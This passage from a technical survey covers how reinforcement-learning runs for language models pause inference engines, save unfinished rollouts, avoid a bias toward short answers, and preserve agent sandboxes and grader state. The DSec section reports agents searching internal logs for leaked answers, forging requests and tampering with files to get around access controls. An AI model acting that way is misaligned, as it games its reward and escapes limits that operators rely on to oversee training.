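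*Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025) argues against in-flight updates because every interrupted rollout has to rebuild its cache at each update, and because mixing policy versions within a rollout slowed learning in the paper's experiments. Laminar, like DORA, finishes each rollout under a single version. Many libraries mix versions anyway, because otherwise they would usually have to wait for long rollouts or throw them away.

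The length of the pause depends mostly on how the weights are transferred. *Miles v0.1* reports 58 seconds for a 744-billion-parameter model with the default method, and 8.5 seconds when training machines write directly into the rollout machines' memory. At one update every 263 seconds, generation would be paused 22% of the time with the default method and 3% with the faster one. According to Hugging Face, the PipelineRL library swaps the weights between tokens, with a gap of only a few milliseconds. Another library, open-instruct, has a mode that replaces the weights piece by piece while generation continues. Some layers are then newer than others, so a token can come from a mix of weights that doesn't match any policy version.

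### Pause controls in vLLM and SGLang

vLLM's pause command has three modes, and only one of them is a pause in the sense used here. The default, "abort", discards unfinished requests and returns their partial text. "Wait" lets running requests finish, and "keep" freezes them. The first two reject new requests until the engine resumes, while "keep" accepts them and holds them in a queue. A separate command aborts requests without pausing the engine, so the controller can send it new work immediately.

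Freezing is difficult when one engine spans many GPUs that have to compute each step together. If some stop while others begin a step and wait for them, the whole engine can hang. *Native RL APIs in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes a fix in which each part of the engine stops scheduling its own requests but still joins any step the others still have to run. Every 32 steps, the parts check whether all of them are ready to stop, and if so they stop together. At 50 steps a second, waiting for this check adds at most about 0.6 seconds.

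SGLang, the inference engine in the Miles run, also aborts by default. Its "retract" mode returns running requests to the waiting queue, so the engine can discard their KV cache and rebuild it later. Its "in place" mode leaves requests where they are, but they still depend on the cache, so an attempt to clear it fails. Miles instead uses "retract" by default. It will not start in "abort" mode if its session server, which stores each rollout's conversation, is in use, because an abort could break the stored history.

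SGLang also has an option, off by default, to stay paused after loading new weights from disk. An operator could use it to keep the engines paused after an ordinary weight update, with all of them on the same policy version and their unfinished requests back in the queue.

A pause command may reach only one engine. With several independent vLLM engines behind a load balancer, the controller has to pause each one separately, and any it misses will keep generating. NVIDIA's *RL Implementation Guide* likewise describes commands in its Dynamo serving software that pause, update and resume one selected worker. If an engine does not support pausing, NVIDIA's training library logs a warning the first time and loads the new weights without pausing or draining.

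Access to these controls also depends on how the engines were launched, so an operator who may need to pause a fleet quickly should set it up in advance. SGLang rejects pause commands if the server has no administrator key, and vLLM accepts them over the network only in developer mode.

### How long a drain takes

Draining requests doesn't finish an agent's rollout, because the agent sends the engine a new request at every turn. vLLM's "wait" mode finishes the current turn and then rejects the next one. In the Miles run, where a reply could have at most 8,192 tokens, finishing the turn would take under three minutes at 50 tokens a second. To finish whole rollouts, the controller has to stop assigning new tasks while the engines continue to serve those already in progress.

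That can take much longer. At the same speed, the longest reasoning rollouts take about 20 minutes, and attempts in the Miles run could last an hour. Wang and colleagues trained models to build entire software repositories. With a 122-billion-parameter model, the average rollout took 1.93 hours, and the longest of the 16 attempts at each task took 2.96 hours on average. With a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, the longest attempt took at least four hours on 61% of tasks.

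Most rollouts are already partway through when a drain begins, but the drain lasts as long as the slowest one. Suppose each rollout in progress has a 1% chance of needing another hour. If the rollouts are independent, the chance that at least one of 128 needs it is

1 − 0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 72%

With 384 rollouts, the most that Wang and colleagues ran at once with their largest model, it is 98%. Real workloads have such heavy tails. *Libra* (2026) reports that the longest 10% of rollouts took more than half of total rollout time in a test on coding tasks. A sensible plan therefore allows for a drain nearly as long as the time limit on a rollout, or about an hour for a run like the one in Miles and more than four hours for one like Alibaba's largest. A pause takes effect in about a second, however long the rollouts are.

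Some systems drain the rollout fleet at every weight transfer, which is practical only when rollouts are short. NVIDIA's library does this by default, waiting for the longest generation to finish before it installs new weights, but it also has an option for in-flight updates.

Draining the rollout fleet doesn't stop learning, because the trainer can keep using rollouts as they finish. In the Miles run, the rollouts in progress could have supplied two more updates, besides any from rollouts already in the buffer.

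### Idle machines and half-paused rollouts

Processor activity is a poor guide to whether a machine has stopped. Suppose every rollout on an engine is waiting for a command to finish in a sandbox. The GPUs are idle, but nobody has paused the engine, and each rollout will continue as soon as its command returns. The fleet has not drained either, although vLLM's "wait" mode could report success immediately because the engine has no requests to finish. *Miles v0.1* treats such rollouts as in progress and counts each toward the limit of 128.

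A trainer with an empty buffer is in a similar position. It isn't producing a new policy version, but it will resume learning when the next batch arrives, without anyone deciding to restart it. These waits can be long. When Wang and colleagues trained their largest model with fixed, separate fleets for comparison, 48 updates took 134.55 hours, or about 2.8 hours each. An outside observer who saw no new policy version from such a run for two hours couldn't conclude that anyone had stopped it.

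Pausing an engine is most awkward while a sandbox is still executing a command. The model can't choose another action, but the command can keep changing files and may leave processes running after it ends. When the command finishes, the harness (the program that passes commands and results between the model and the sandbox) requests the next turn from the engine. An engine in "keep" mode queues that request, and the harness waits.

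Wang and colleagues warn that a harness can stall or time out if nothing answers its requests, so that an attempt fails for reasons unrelated to the model's decisions. The harnesses they used also had no general way to save a live attempt and resume it later. Their system therefore redirects requests to another engine when it takes one out of service, which helps when part of the fleet stops but not when all of it does. The one-hour limit in the Miles run counted wall-clock time, so every rollout in progress would have timed out during a two-hour pause. The engines would have kept all their requests, but the pause would have had the effect of an abort unless the operator had also suspended the harnesses, their time limits and the sandboxes.

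## Unfinished and unused rollouts

A paused engine keeps its rollouts only while its program stays loaded. If an operator releases the machines, or a machine fails, the run can continue only the rollouts that the system has recorded elsewhere. Sheng and colleagues note that earlier systems kept no such records, so a failed machine lost all its work in progress. A single complex rollout could take hours to replace.

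Discarding rollouts when a run stops wastes the time spent generating them. A less obvious problem is that the model may answer differently when it attempts the same task again, so a run that keeps some old attempts and replaces others can end up training on a different mix of answers.

### What to save at each stage

When a run stops, some rollouts are still in progress, others have finished and are waiting for a grade, and the rest are graded and waiting in the buffer for the trainer. Each group needs slightly different records.

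| Record | In progress | Waiting for a grade | In the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and group | yes | yes | yes |
| Tokens, with the probability and policy version of each | yes | yes | yes |
| Expert choices (some models only) | yes | yes | yes |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | yes | no | no |
| KV cache | optional | no | no |
| Material for the grader, such as tests or final files | yes | yes | no |
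| Reward | no | no | yes |

The trainer uses the probabilities for importance sampling and the policy versions to apply the maximum-age rule. The task and group show which rollouts belong together and which tasks are unfinished. A graded rollout can still be unusable if its group is incomplete. With groups of eight, for example, a stop can leave seven complete rollouts that can't be used until the eighth is finished.

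Most of the largest open models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Small differences in arithmetic between the inference engine and the trainer can lead them to select different experts for the same token, which can change the token's probability a lot. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) proposes recording the engine's choices and having the trainer reuse them. In one of its runs without this record, a model with 30 billion parameters collapsed at about step 60. By then, the engine and the trainer gave probabilities that differed by over a factor of two for more than 10% of tokens. With the record, that share stayed below 0.01%. Reusing the choices made each training step about 3% slower.

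These records are small compared with the KV cache. For the same 30-billion-parameter model, a rollout of 65,536 tokens (the longest that the Miles run allowed) would need roughly the following space:

| Record | Bytes per token | One rollout | 128 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, probabilities and policy versions | about 12 | 0.8 MB | 0.1 GB |
| Expert choices | 768 | 50 MB | 6.4 GB |
| KV cache | 98,304 | 6.4 GB | 825 GB |

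For every rollout, a system can easily save everything except the cache. It doesn't need to save the cache, because an engine with the right weights can rebuild it from the tokens.

### DeepSeek's token-by-token log

DeepSeek's rollout service relies on this. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a GPU cluster whose scheduler can take machines away from any job at any time, so the company designed the service to lose almost nothing when that happens:

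1. Each time the engine generates a token, the service immediately adds it to a log for that request. Engineers call this a write-ahead log.
2. When the scheduler reclaims the machines, the service pauses the engine and saves the KV caches of all unfinished requests.
3. When machines become available again, the service loads the logs and caches, and the engine generates the next token.
4. If a hardware failure has destroyed a cache, the engine processes the logged tokens again to rebuild it, and then continues.

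Rebuilding a cache is much faster than generating the text again, because an engine can process existing tokens in parallel. At 50 tokens a second, 30,000 tokens take ten minutes to generate, while reprocessing them would normally take seconds. The time still adds up in a run that moves rollouts often. When Hu and colleagues tested DORA, reusing caches cut the average rollout time from 183 seconds to 166.

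The published description mentions only tokens in the log. If the log has no probabilities, the engine can recover them while rebuilding the cache, but only if it still has the weights that generated the text. After a restart under newer weights, it would compute different probabilities, so logging the original ones from the start is safer.

A cache that is still in memory after a crash may be unusable. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 58 public reports of crashes and hangs in four inference engines. In 48 of them, the failure had not affected the model's weights or the block of memory set aside for the cache, but the cached values were reusable in only 9. An engine can crash while writing new values, leaving no record of which ones it finished. The paper's system therefore keeps the weights and the memory block, discards the cached values, and rebuilds them from logged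 tokens. A standby program can take over in about a second. Without one, the team's setup needed about 30 seconds to detect a failure and another 38.5 seconds to rebuild the engine.

Some systems save progress less often. RobustRL, built by Chen and colleagues, saves a rollout after each tool call and can then move it to another machine. A crash loses only the current turn, which would be at most about three minutes of generation under the Miles run's limits. Neither kind of log restores the files in an agent's sandbox, which must be saved separately.

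### How regeneration can favor short answers

*DeepSeek-V4* gives a second reason for keeping a log. If a system keeps its finished answers and restarts the unfinished ones from the beginning, the batch will contain too many short answers.

Suppose that half of the model's answers take one minute and half take ten. The system starts 100 attempts and is interrupted at minute five. It keeps the 50 short answers, which have finished, discards the 50 long ones, and starts 50 new attempts. About half of the new attempts turn out short, so the batch ends up with about 75 short answers and 25 long ones.

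If *p* is the normal share of short answers, their share after one interruption is

*p* + (1 − *p*)*p* = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

After *k* interruptions, each five minutes into the new attempts, the share of short answers is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁺¹, where *p* is the probability that an attempt produces a short answer. With *p* = 0.5, two interruptions give 87.5% short answers and three give about 94%. If the interruptions never stopped, no long answer would finish.

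The bias affects learning because long answers are often better on hard problems. Suppose that long answers are correct 60% of the time and short ones 20%. A normal batch of 100 answers would contain 30 correct long answers and 10 correct short ones. After the interruption, it would contain about 15 correct answers of each kind, giving the trainer much weaker evidence that longer reasoning helps. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, regenerating unfinished requests makes the model more prone to short answers with each interruption.

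Importance sampling doesn't correct for the unfinished attempts that the system discarded. The recorded probabilities are correct for every answer in the batch, but they don't reflect the discarding.

The example exaggerates the likely bias in one respect, because it assumes that any task is equally likely to produce a short or a long answer. In practice, length depends heavily on the task. *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that response lengths across a batch had a standard deviation of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. Among attempts at the same task, it was usually below 1,500 with one training algorithm and below 2,400 with another. The bias comes only from the variation within each task, because if a hard task nearly always produces a long answer, a second attempt will probably be long too.

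### Repeating an answer with a fixed seed

Another way to avoid the bias is to regenerate exactly the same answers. An engine chooses each token using a pseudorandom number generator, which produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. If the system saves and reuses the seed, an answer that was going to be long will still be long.

This works only if the engine is deterministic and "batch-invariant", meaning that the other requests the GPU is processing don't affect a request's result. In many engines, those other requests can change the result slightly, and a tiny change can alter one token and then everything after it. This repeatability also matters for judging whether a resumed run is the same run. The engine also needs the original weights, which a run that has moved on to a newer policy version may no longer have.

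DeepSeek has built software with these properties but still prefers the log, because a fixed seed saves no generation time. In the example, regenerating the existing text of each of the 50 long answers would take five minutes, whereas a log would let the system continue them almost immediately.

### How NVIDIA's library saves the buffer

NVIDIA's NeMo RL library, by contrast, doesn't try to save rollouts in progress. NVIDIA says each checkpoint includes a copy of the rollout buffer, along with the policy version that generated each rollout and the training step that will use it. The checkpoint also includes a position in the dataset, which determines what happens to everything that isn't in the buffer.

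Suppose that the trainer has used prompts 1 to 320, and the next 32 have gone to the engines. When NVIDIA's library saves a checkpoint, the rollout groups for 20 of those prompts are in the buffer and the other 12 are still in progress. The checkpoint records prompt 321, the first that the trainer has not yet used, as the data loader's position. After a restart, the loader goes through prompts 321 to 352 again, skips the 20 that are already in the buffer, and sends the other 12 to be attempted from scratch. If the checkpoint recorded prompt 353, the next one due to be sent, the resumed run would skip the 12 unfinished prompts.

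After restoring the buffer, the library also drops groups meant for training steps that are already over and groups that exceed the age limit. If a step has only part of its batch, the library keeps that part and generates only the missing groups. If the buffer is too full, the library prioritizes the groups that the trainer will need soonest.

The resumed run should then neither skip a prompt nor train on one twice. But a run that resumes from a checkpoint made before NVIDIA introduced this method goes back to recording the loader's latest position and can skip prompts, as does every run that descends from it. The same happens if the dataset stores its extra information in a format that the library can't label. The library logs each of these cases, so an operator who needs an exact account of the training data should check the logs before stopping the run. Some runs also allow the library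 to drop a prompt after repeated failures, and restarting doesn't bring it back.

### Keeping everything or replacing everything

An operator can also tell NVIDIA's library to ignore the saved buffer and regenerate all 32 groups. NVIDIA recommends this option to users who want to avoid a bias toward short rollouts, but *DeepSeek-V4* warns that regeneration causes that bias.

There is no real conflict, because the two documents describe regenerating different things. The bias comes from keeping the rollouts that finished and replacing the ones that didn't. A system can avoid it by continuing every unfinished rollout, as DeepSeek does, or by replacing the finished and unfinished ones alike, as NVIDIA's option does. For the example of 100 attempts with an interruption at minute five, the choices compare as follows:

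| What the system does after the interruption | Short answers | Long answers | Generation time lost, added over all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues the unfinished attempts from a log | 50 | 50 | almost none |
| Drops the unfinished attempts | 50 | 0 | 250 minutes |
| Replaces only the unfinished attempts | 75 | 25 | 250 minutes |
| Repeats the unfinished attempts with the same seeds | 50 | 50 | 250 minutes |
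| Replaces all the attempts | 50 | 50 | 300 minutes |

Replacing all the attempts loses only 50 minutes more than replacing just the unfinished ones, because the finished attempts were the quick ones. A system with no token log can therefore remove the bias with fairly little extra time lost. The extra loss would be greater for a run that had a large buffer when it stopped.

NVIDIA's default is to keep the finished groups and regenerate the others, so it does carry some bias. It is smaller than in the table because the library replaces whole groups. With four attempts per group and the same odds, only one group in 16 would consist entirely of short answers and finish before minute five. The library would keep that group and regenerate the other 15, including their short answers. Short answers would then make up

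1/16 + (15/16 × 1/2) ≈ 53%

of the total, compared with 75% when the system replaces attempts one by one. The calculation treats all tasks as alike. In a real buffer, the finished groups come mostly from tasks with short answers, so the first batches after a restart may still lean toward easier tasks.

Emptying the buffer removes the bias in NVIDIA's library because the library assigns each prompt to a particular training step and waits for that step's whole batch. Many asynchronous systems train on whichever groups finish first, so discarding the buffer when the run stops can't undo any training already done on the quick groups from a set of tasks.

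An empty buffer can also bias the first batches toward short rollouts, because groups of short rollouts finish first. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes this problem at the start of a run. Before the first update, its system generates several times as many rollouts as one batch needs, which gives long ones time to finish. It then sorts the buffer by length, divides it into as many bins as a batch has rollouts, and takes one rollout from each bin. A run that restarts with an empty buffer has the same problem and would benefit from the same precautions.

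### Carrying unfinished rollouts across updates

Continuing every unfinished rollout avoids the bias with the least compute, but the weights may have changed by the time a rollout resumes. The best evidence that a model can still learn from a rollout generated by more than one version of the weights comes from partial-rollout methods, which deliberately interrupt long rollouts so training doesn't have to wait for them.

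Moonshot AI used an early version of this method to train Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from 2025. Gholipour and colleagues describe how its system saved a long, unfinished rollout and continued it in a later step. The system could leave the older segments out of the update, so that the model learned only from text generated by its current version. This made it practical to train with texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

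In *APRIL*'s experiments, each training step needed 256 rollouts, but the system started 512 and stopped generating as soon as 256 had finished. It saved the unfinished rollouts and resumed them in the next step under the new weights, before starting any new ones. About 40% of the tokens in a typical step were generated in earlier steps, and no rollout spanned more than five policy versions.

The team trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems with two algorithms, which gave 12 comparisons with ordinary training. Generation was 22.5% faster on average. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose by an average of 2.1 percentage points, mostly because two runs gained 8.2 and 12.8 points. The other ten gained about 0.4 points on average, and four of the 12 got slightly worse. The method may look better than it is because, in several of the ordinary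 runs, answers suddenly grew until they all hit the length limit, and scores dropped. The results are good evidence that frequent interruptions did no serious harm to these models, and weaker evidence that they helped. The experiments covered only small models and mathematics problems without tools.

*ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Baidu, warns that *APRIL*'s method changes the order of training even though it eventually finishes every rollout. Short answers to easier questions come first and long ones later, so the difficulty of the batches keeps shifting, which could slow learning. Baidu's system still resumes unfinished rollouts, but it trains on the batches of questions in their original order. While it waits for the slowest answers in one batch, it starts generating answers for the next ones.

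*Frontis-MA1* (2026) suggests that the imbalance between tasks can be small. Its system trained a model on machine-learning engineering tasks and sent each group to the trainer as soon as that group finished. In two runs, the number of training steps that used each task stayed within two of the median. But that count covers whole runs, so it wouldn't show whether hard tasks tended to arrive late or whether the answers to each task became shorter.

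How well training tolerates interrupted rollouts also depends on the algorithm. *BAPO* (2025) tested training with partial rollouts and found that a method that adjusts its limits on the probability ratios during training was more stable than plain GRPO.

Mixture-of-experts models add a difficulty with the recorded expert choices. Suppose that version 10 generated the first 10,000 tokens of a rollout. After an update, the engine rebuilds the cache with version 11, which may choose different experts for those same tokens, and then generates the rest. To match what the engine did, the trainer should use version 10's choices when it learns from the early tokens. For the later tokens, it should use version 11's choices throughout, because the later text depended on the rebuilt cache. It can't do both in a single pass. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference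 Routers* describes three solutions:

- The trainer can process the two parts separately, which takes extra computation.
- The engine can reuse version 10's choices when it rebuilds the cache, which requires changes to its software.
- The engine can keep the old cache, which is simple but leaves the new weights working from outdated values.

The last option is unavailable if a hardware failure has destroyed the cache.

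The age limit can also bring back the bias against long answers. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a system that discards a rollout if its oldest part is more than three updates old. Long rollouts span the most updates, so they are the most likely to exceed the limit. *VenusRL* (2026) reduces this risk by giving a rollout top priority once it reaches the last policy version at which it can still finish in time. *TAILROLL* (2026) instead ends the slow rollouts in a group once enough of the group is complete. It keeps their partial text by using loss masking, which excludes chosen tokens from the update.

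These systems measure a rollout's age in trainer updates, not time, so saved rollouts don't become stale while the trainer is stopped, even for a month. They can become stale if an operator stops only the rollout fleet. If the trainer then makes four more updates from its buffer, every rollout that was in progress will exceed an age limit of three updates, and the run will lose mostly long rollouts.

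## Environments and graders: state outside the model

A token log is enough to resume a rollout on a mathematics problem, because it contains everything the model has done. An agent's rollout also depends on a sandbox, where earlier commands have changed files and started programs. When the rollout resumes, the sandbox has to match the conversation, or the model will continue from an inaccurate description of the sandbox. Training on the finished rollout also depends on the grader, another system outside the model.

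### What a half-finished task leaves in its sandbox

Suppose a model has to fix a bug in an online shop. It has installed a missing library, edited two files, started the shop's database and web server in the background, and put a test item in a shopping basket, which the server keeps in memory. The run stops just before the model opens the basket page. The conversation contains every command and its output, including a message that the server is running.

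If the system continues this conversation in a new sandbox, the model's next command fails because the server isn't running. The library is also missing, and the two files are back to their original versions. The model might redo the lost work, or it might spend the rest of the attempt looking for a bug that doesn't exist. If it fails, training will discourage the choices it made, even though they were reasonable at the time.

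Restoring the sandbox's files would bring back the library and the edits but not the database or the server, and restarting those two would produce an empty basket.

| State | In the example | Conversation only | Conversation and files | Full snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | library, two edited files | lost | restored | restored |
| Running processes | database, web server | lost | lost | restored |
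| Memory | contents of the basket | lost | lost | restored |
| Connections inside the sandbox | server to database | lost | lost | restored by some systems |
| Connections to outside services | an unfinished download | lost | lost | need reopening |

Desktop tasks leave even more state outside the model. *BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) describes sandboxes for models that operate desktop software. In these sandboxes, a task with a web browser involves about 40 processes. If the applications use the host machine's display software, the open windows and the clipboard are outside the sandbox, and a copy of the sandbox won't include them. BunshinRL therefore runs the whole display inside each sandbox.

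### Keeping, saving or rebuilding a sandbox

The simplest way to preserve a sandbox is to leave it in place, either running or frozen. Nothing is copied, so no state can be lost in copying. The main drawback is memory use. *BunshinRL* gives the example of 256 sandboxes at 4 GB each, which need 1 TB in total. The operator also can't release the machines, and if a machine fails, its sandboxes are lost.

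A snapshot is a saved copy that can outlast the machine. It has to capture files and memory at the same instant. If the files revert to an earlier state while the programs keep running, a program can still have in memory the contents of a file that no longer exists.

Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, made snapshots much faster by saving only what has changed. In the coding tasks they studied, an average step changed 12.2% of the memory in use and about 0.005% of the file data. DeltaBox handles the two separately:

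- For files, it makes the current top layer of the file system read-only and adds an empty writable layer above it. Going back means switching to an earlier set of layers.
- For memory, it creates a frozen duplicate of the agent's process, which shares all unchanged memory with the original. It also writes a copy to disk in the background.

Both steps happen while the agent waits for the model's next reply, so they cause no delay. Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with replaying commands and with two products that save whole virtual machines, E2B and CubeSandbox. The workload was a search through possible code repairs, which returned to an earlier state about 28 times per task.

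| Method | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox, from a frozen duplicate in memory | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |
| DeltaBox, from the saved copy | 10.8 ms | 9.3 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| Fresh copy of the files, then replay | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |

DeltaBox's times apply to a virtual machine that is still running. If the operator releases the machine, the frozen duplicates disappear, and a later restart has to create a new virtual machine and load the saved copy from storage. The times for E2B and CubeSandbox are probably a better guide to that case, although they don't include moving data between machines. Saving 128 sandboxes of 4 GB each would mean writing 512 GB, which takes about 51 seconds at a combined 10 GB a second. The difference between two milliseconds and a minute matters a great deal to a system that takes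 a snapshot after every command, but hardly matters for a stop that lasts hours.

The remaining option is to start a new sandbox and replay the commands from the beginning. This needs very little storage, but it took about 14 seconds in Dong and colleagues' test. Repeating the agent's actions accounted for 51% of that time, and restarting the agent and reloading its indexes for another 45%. Longer rollouts take longer to replay, and if a rollout ran a ten-minute test suite, the replay has to run it again.

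Replay can also produce a different result from the original run. Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, trained models to operate phone and computer interfaces, where pages load at varying speeds and animations affect timing. A click that hit a button the first time might hit a loading screen when replayed. Restoring a snapshot took about 3 seconds in each of their two environments, while replaying ten steps took 15.7 seconds in one and 11.3 seconds in the other.

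Snapshots and replay work well together because many commands only read files and can be repeated harmlessly. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, 77% of the snapshots came after such commands. DeltaBox has an option to skip those snapshots, restore the last full one, and rerun the read-only commands.

Other commands are unsafe to repeat. A command that adds a line to a file adds a second line if it runs twice, and one that places a test order places two orders. A command is idempotent if running it twice has the same effect as running it once.

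### How DeepSeek's DSec preserves sandboxes

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes how DeepSeek dealt with this problem in production. DSec provides the sandboxes for the company's training and evaluation. One unit of about 160 machines runs some 3 million sandboxes on a typical day and has held more than 380,000 at once. A single job can request 32,000 sandboxes.

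DSec offers several kinds of sandbox. Most are containers, which share an operating-system kernel with other containers on the same machine, or microVMs, which are small virtual machines with their own kernels. Half of the containers last less than 17.4 minutes, but 1% last more than three hours. Losing those long tasks would waste the most work.

Sandboxes run on separate machines from the GPU job, so they can survive when the job loses its machines. But in the original design, the harness (the agent loop) ran with the GPU job and was lost with it. The sandbox could then be at a later point in the rollout than the training system's saved copy.

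DSec solved this with an ordered log of every command and its result. Suppose the agent in the shop example has run 12 commands, and command 11 placed a test order. The GPU job stops, and its saved state reaches only command 9:

1. DSec keeps the sandbox, which already contains the effects of all 12 commands.
2. When the job gets its GPUs back, the training system restores the rollout as it was after command 9.
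3. The agent loop sends commands 10, 11 and 12 again. DSec finds them in the log and returns the recorded results without running anything.
4. Command 13 is new, so DSec runs it in the sandbox.

The shop ends up with one test order, and the agent receives the same output as before. DSec keeps the sandbox and uses the log to bring the agent loop up to date, unlike the replay in Dong and colleagues' test, which rebuilt a sandbox by running its commands again.

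The method depends on the agent sending the same commands as before. If the model regenerated command 10 and chose something different, the sandbox would still contain the effects of the old commands 10 to 12. DeepSeek's token log helps because it preserves the model's original text. But if a command takes effect and the system fails before recording the result, such a log doesn't show whether the command is safe to run again.

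With DeepSeek-V4.1, the company moved the agent loop onto DSec and stopped relying on the command log for recovery. Each rollout now has an agent sandbox, which holds the agent's software and tools, and a worker container, which directs the rollout and communicates with the trainer. Together they hold the rollout's complete state, so when a GPU job restarts, it reconnects to them and continues. This is simpler because there are no longer two records of the same rollout that can conflict.

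### What happens when DSec pauses a sandbox

Keeping every sandbox running during a long interruption would waste memory. One DSec unit has about 250 TB of memory, or roughly 0.66 GB per sandbox when it holds 380,000 sandboxes. So when a GPU job loses its machines, the training system sends a pause request to each of the job's sandboxes.

DSec pauses a container by freezing all its processes and then moving much of their memory to disk. It pauses a microVM by saving the memory and execution state in a snapshot and ending the virtual machine's process. When a later request arrives for a paused sandbox, DSec automatically resumes the sandbox and then carries out the request.

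That is convenient after a preemption, but it makes pausing an unreliable way to stop a sandbox, because a delayed retry or a monitoring script could wake one that an operator meant to keep frozen. All requests pass through DSec's API servers, so an operator could block a job's requests there if the servers can tell which job each request belongs to.

An idle sandbox can also expire. DSec deletes sandboxes after a set time so that abandoned ones don't use up memory, and sample code from Huang and colleagues sets an idle limit of 300, presumably seconds. Before a planned stop, an operator should check whether pausing a sandbox also pauses this countdown. Huang and colleagues tested how quickly DSec starts sandboxes and how much memory it saves, but not how long pausing and resuming take.

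Recovery records also need protection, because agents may tamper with them. During training at DeepSeek, agents searched DSec's internal logs for leaked answers and tried to forge user requests by writing directly to its communication channels. One agent tried to get around the new access controls by swapping the contents of two files, which damaged the file system and shut it down. DeepSeek now restricts access to the logs and channels even for programs with full administrator rights inside the sandbox.

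### Effects on outside services

Restoring a snapshot returns the sandbox to an earlier state but doesn't undo changes made outside it. Suppose an agent saves a snapshot, adds a customer to an external database, and then loses its machine. The restored agent has no record of adding the customer and will probably do it again.

Dong and colleagues distinguish requests that are safe to repeat, such as downloading a package, from those that change something on a remote service. The second kind requires measures outside the sandbox. The service can group changes into a transaction that it cancels if the agent doesn't finish, the system can hold back outgoing changes until they are certain to be kept, or a later action can reverse the change, though none of these methods works for an email that has already been sent.

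Network restrictions limit the changes a task can make to outside systems. DSec gives each sandbox a list of permitted destinations and can change the list while the sandbox runs. A task that can only download packages leaves very little to undo. An operator could also cut off all outside access before a stop, though a command in the middle of a request might fail.

Connections to outside services need separate treatment even if no data has changed. While a program is frozen, a server it is connected to may time out and close its end of the connection. If the system makes several copies of a sandbox, the server also can't treat them all as the same client. *BunshinRL* therefore restores connections within a sandbox but closes those to outside services, so each copy has to reconnect. Chai and colleagues also close existing network connections. A program that can't reconnect, or whose login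 has expired, will fail even if everything else is restored perfectly.

Checking a restored sandbox is difficult too. Chai and colleagues confirm that its services respond and that it can produce a screenshot, and they compare observations and test results from before and after. They acknowledge that these checks don't prove the two states are identical or guarantee that they will behave alike afterward.

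### Stopping the environment fleet

A command left running while the engines are paused can keep filling the disk. An agent at DeepSeek once ran `yes`, a standard program that prints the same line until someone stops it. DSec was recording the output and accumulated tens of gigabytes. Pausing only the engines would not have stopped the program.

As with GPUs, low processor use doesn't show that a sandbox has stopped. About 90% of DSec's sandboxes use, on average, at most 5% of the processing power they requested, because they spend most of their time waiting for the model. A running web server with no visitors uses about as little processing power as a frozen one.

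Some systems also run commands that the model hasn't chosen. BunshinRL predicts an agent's next commands from earlier attempts and runs them in a copy of the sandbox while the model is still reasoning. The result is ready early if the prediction is right, and the system discards the copy if it is wrong. In a test on desktop tasks, this reduced the time for one pass through the training tasks from 20.8 to 19.2 minutes. If an operator pauses the engines of such a run, the sandboxes may still be executing commands that the model hasn't requested.

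The environment fleet therefore needs its own stop command. The controller must first stop creating sandboxes, and then the operator can either let the current commands finish or freeze them. Freezing is quicker and can preserve the exact state, but time limits may expire before the sandbox resumes.

The system must also distinguish a deliberate stop from a failure by the agent. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes training in which agents sometimes deleted essential files or crashed their environments. The system counts such a crash as a failed attempt and reports it to the training software, which discourages the model from causing more. If the system treated an operator's shutdown of the sandboxes the same way, every unfinished attempt would count as a failure. Long attempts would be penalized most often because they are the most likely to be unfinished. It is safer to leave interrupted attempts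 unscored and exclude them from training until they resume.

Environments fail often enough that training systems already need a rule for handling the failures. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba. Alibaba used it on more than 3,000 GPUs to train a model for its coding product. In 7 of 60 training steps, environments had long failures while starting up. In a smaller test with 32 GPUs, steps averaged 366 seconds without environment failures and 513 seconds with them.

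### What graders hold

A grader's state is usually much smaller than a sandbox's. The simplest grader is a rule that compares the final answer with a stored one. Some graders run a test suite on the agent's code, and others use a reward model, which is a neural network trained to predict how good an answer is. A language-model judge reads the attempt and scores it according to a prompt, often with a rubric that lists what to reward.

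Teacher models do a similar job in on-policy distillation, a method for passing skills from several models to one. The student generates a rollout, and a teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token at each position. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The teacher therefore determines what the student learns from the rollout, even though it doesn't assign a score.

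| Grader | Settings to record | State that changes during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | code, reference answers | none |
| Test suite | tests, time limits, type of machine | the sandbox, until the tests finish |
| Reward model with fixed weights | weights | queue of ungraded attempts |
| Language-model judge with fixed weights | weights, prompt, rubric, sampling settings | queue of ungraded attempts |
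| Teacher model | weights, the tasks it covers | queue; set of active teachers |
| Grader that keeps averages or learns during the run | the same as for its type | averages, weights, optimizer state |

Gao and colleagues treat a reward model with fixed weights as stateless, meaning that each score depends only on the attempt and the settings. An operator can shut down such a grader and restart it from the same files. The system can also rebuild the queue by resubmitting saved attempts, but it should skip those that already have scores, because a judge that samples its answers might score them differently the second time.

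The state in the last row of the table needs a proper checkpoint. prime-rl's running averages of past rewards, which are lost when the controller restarts, are a small example. If a developer updates a reward model while the policy is training, restoring only the policy would pair it with a reward model from a different point in training.

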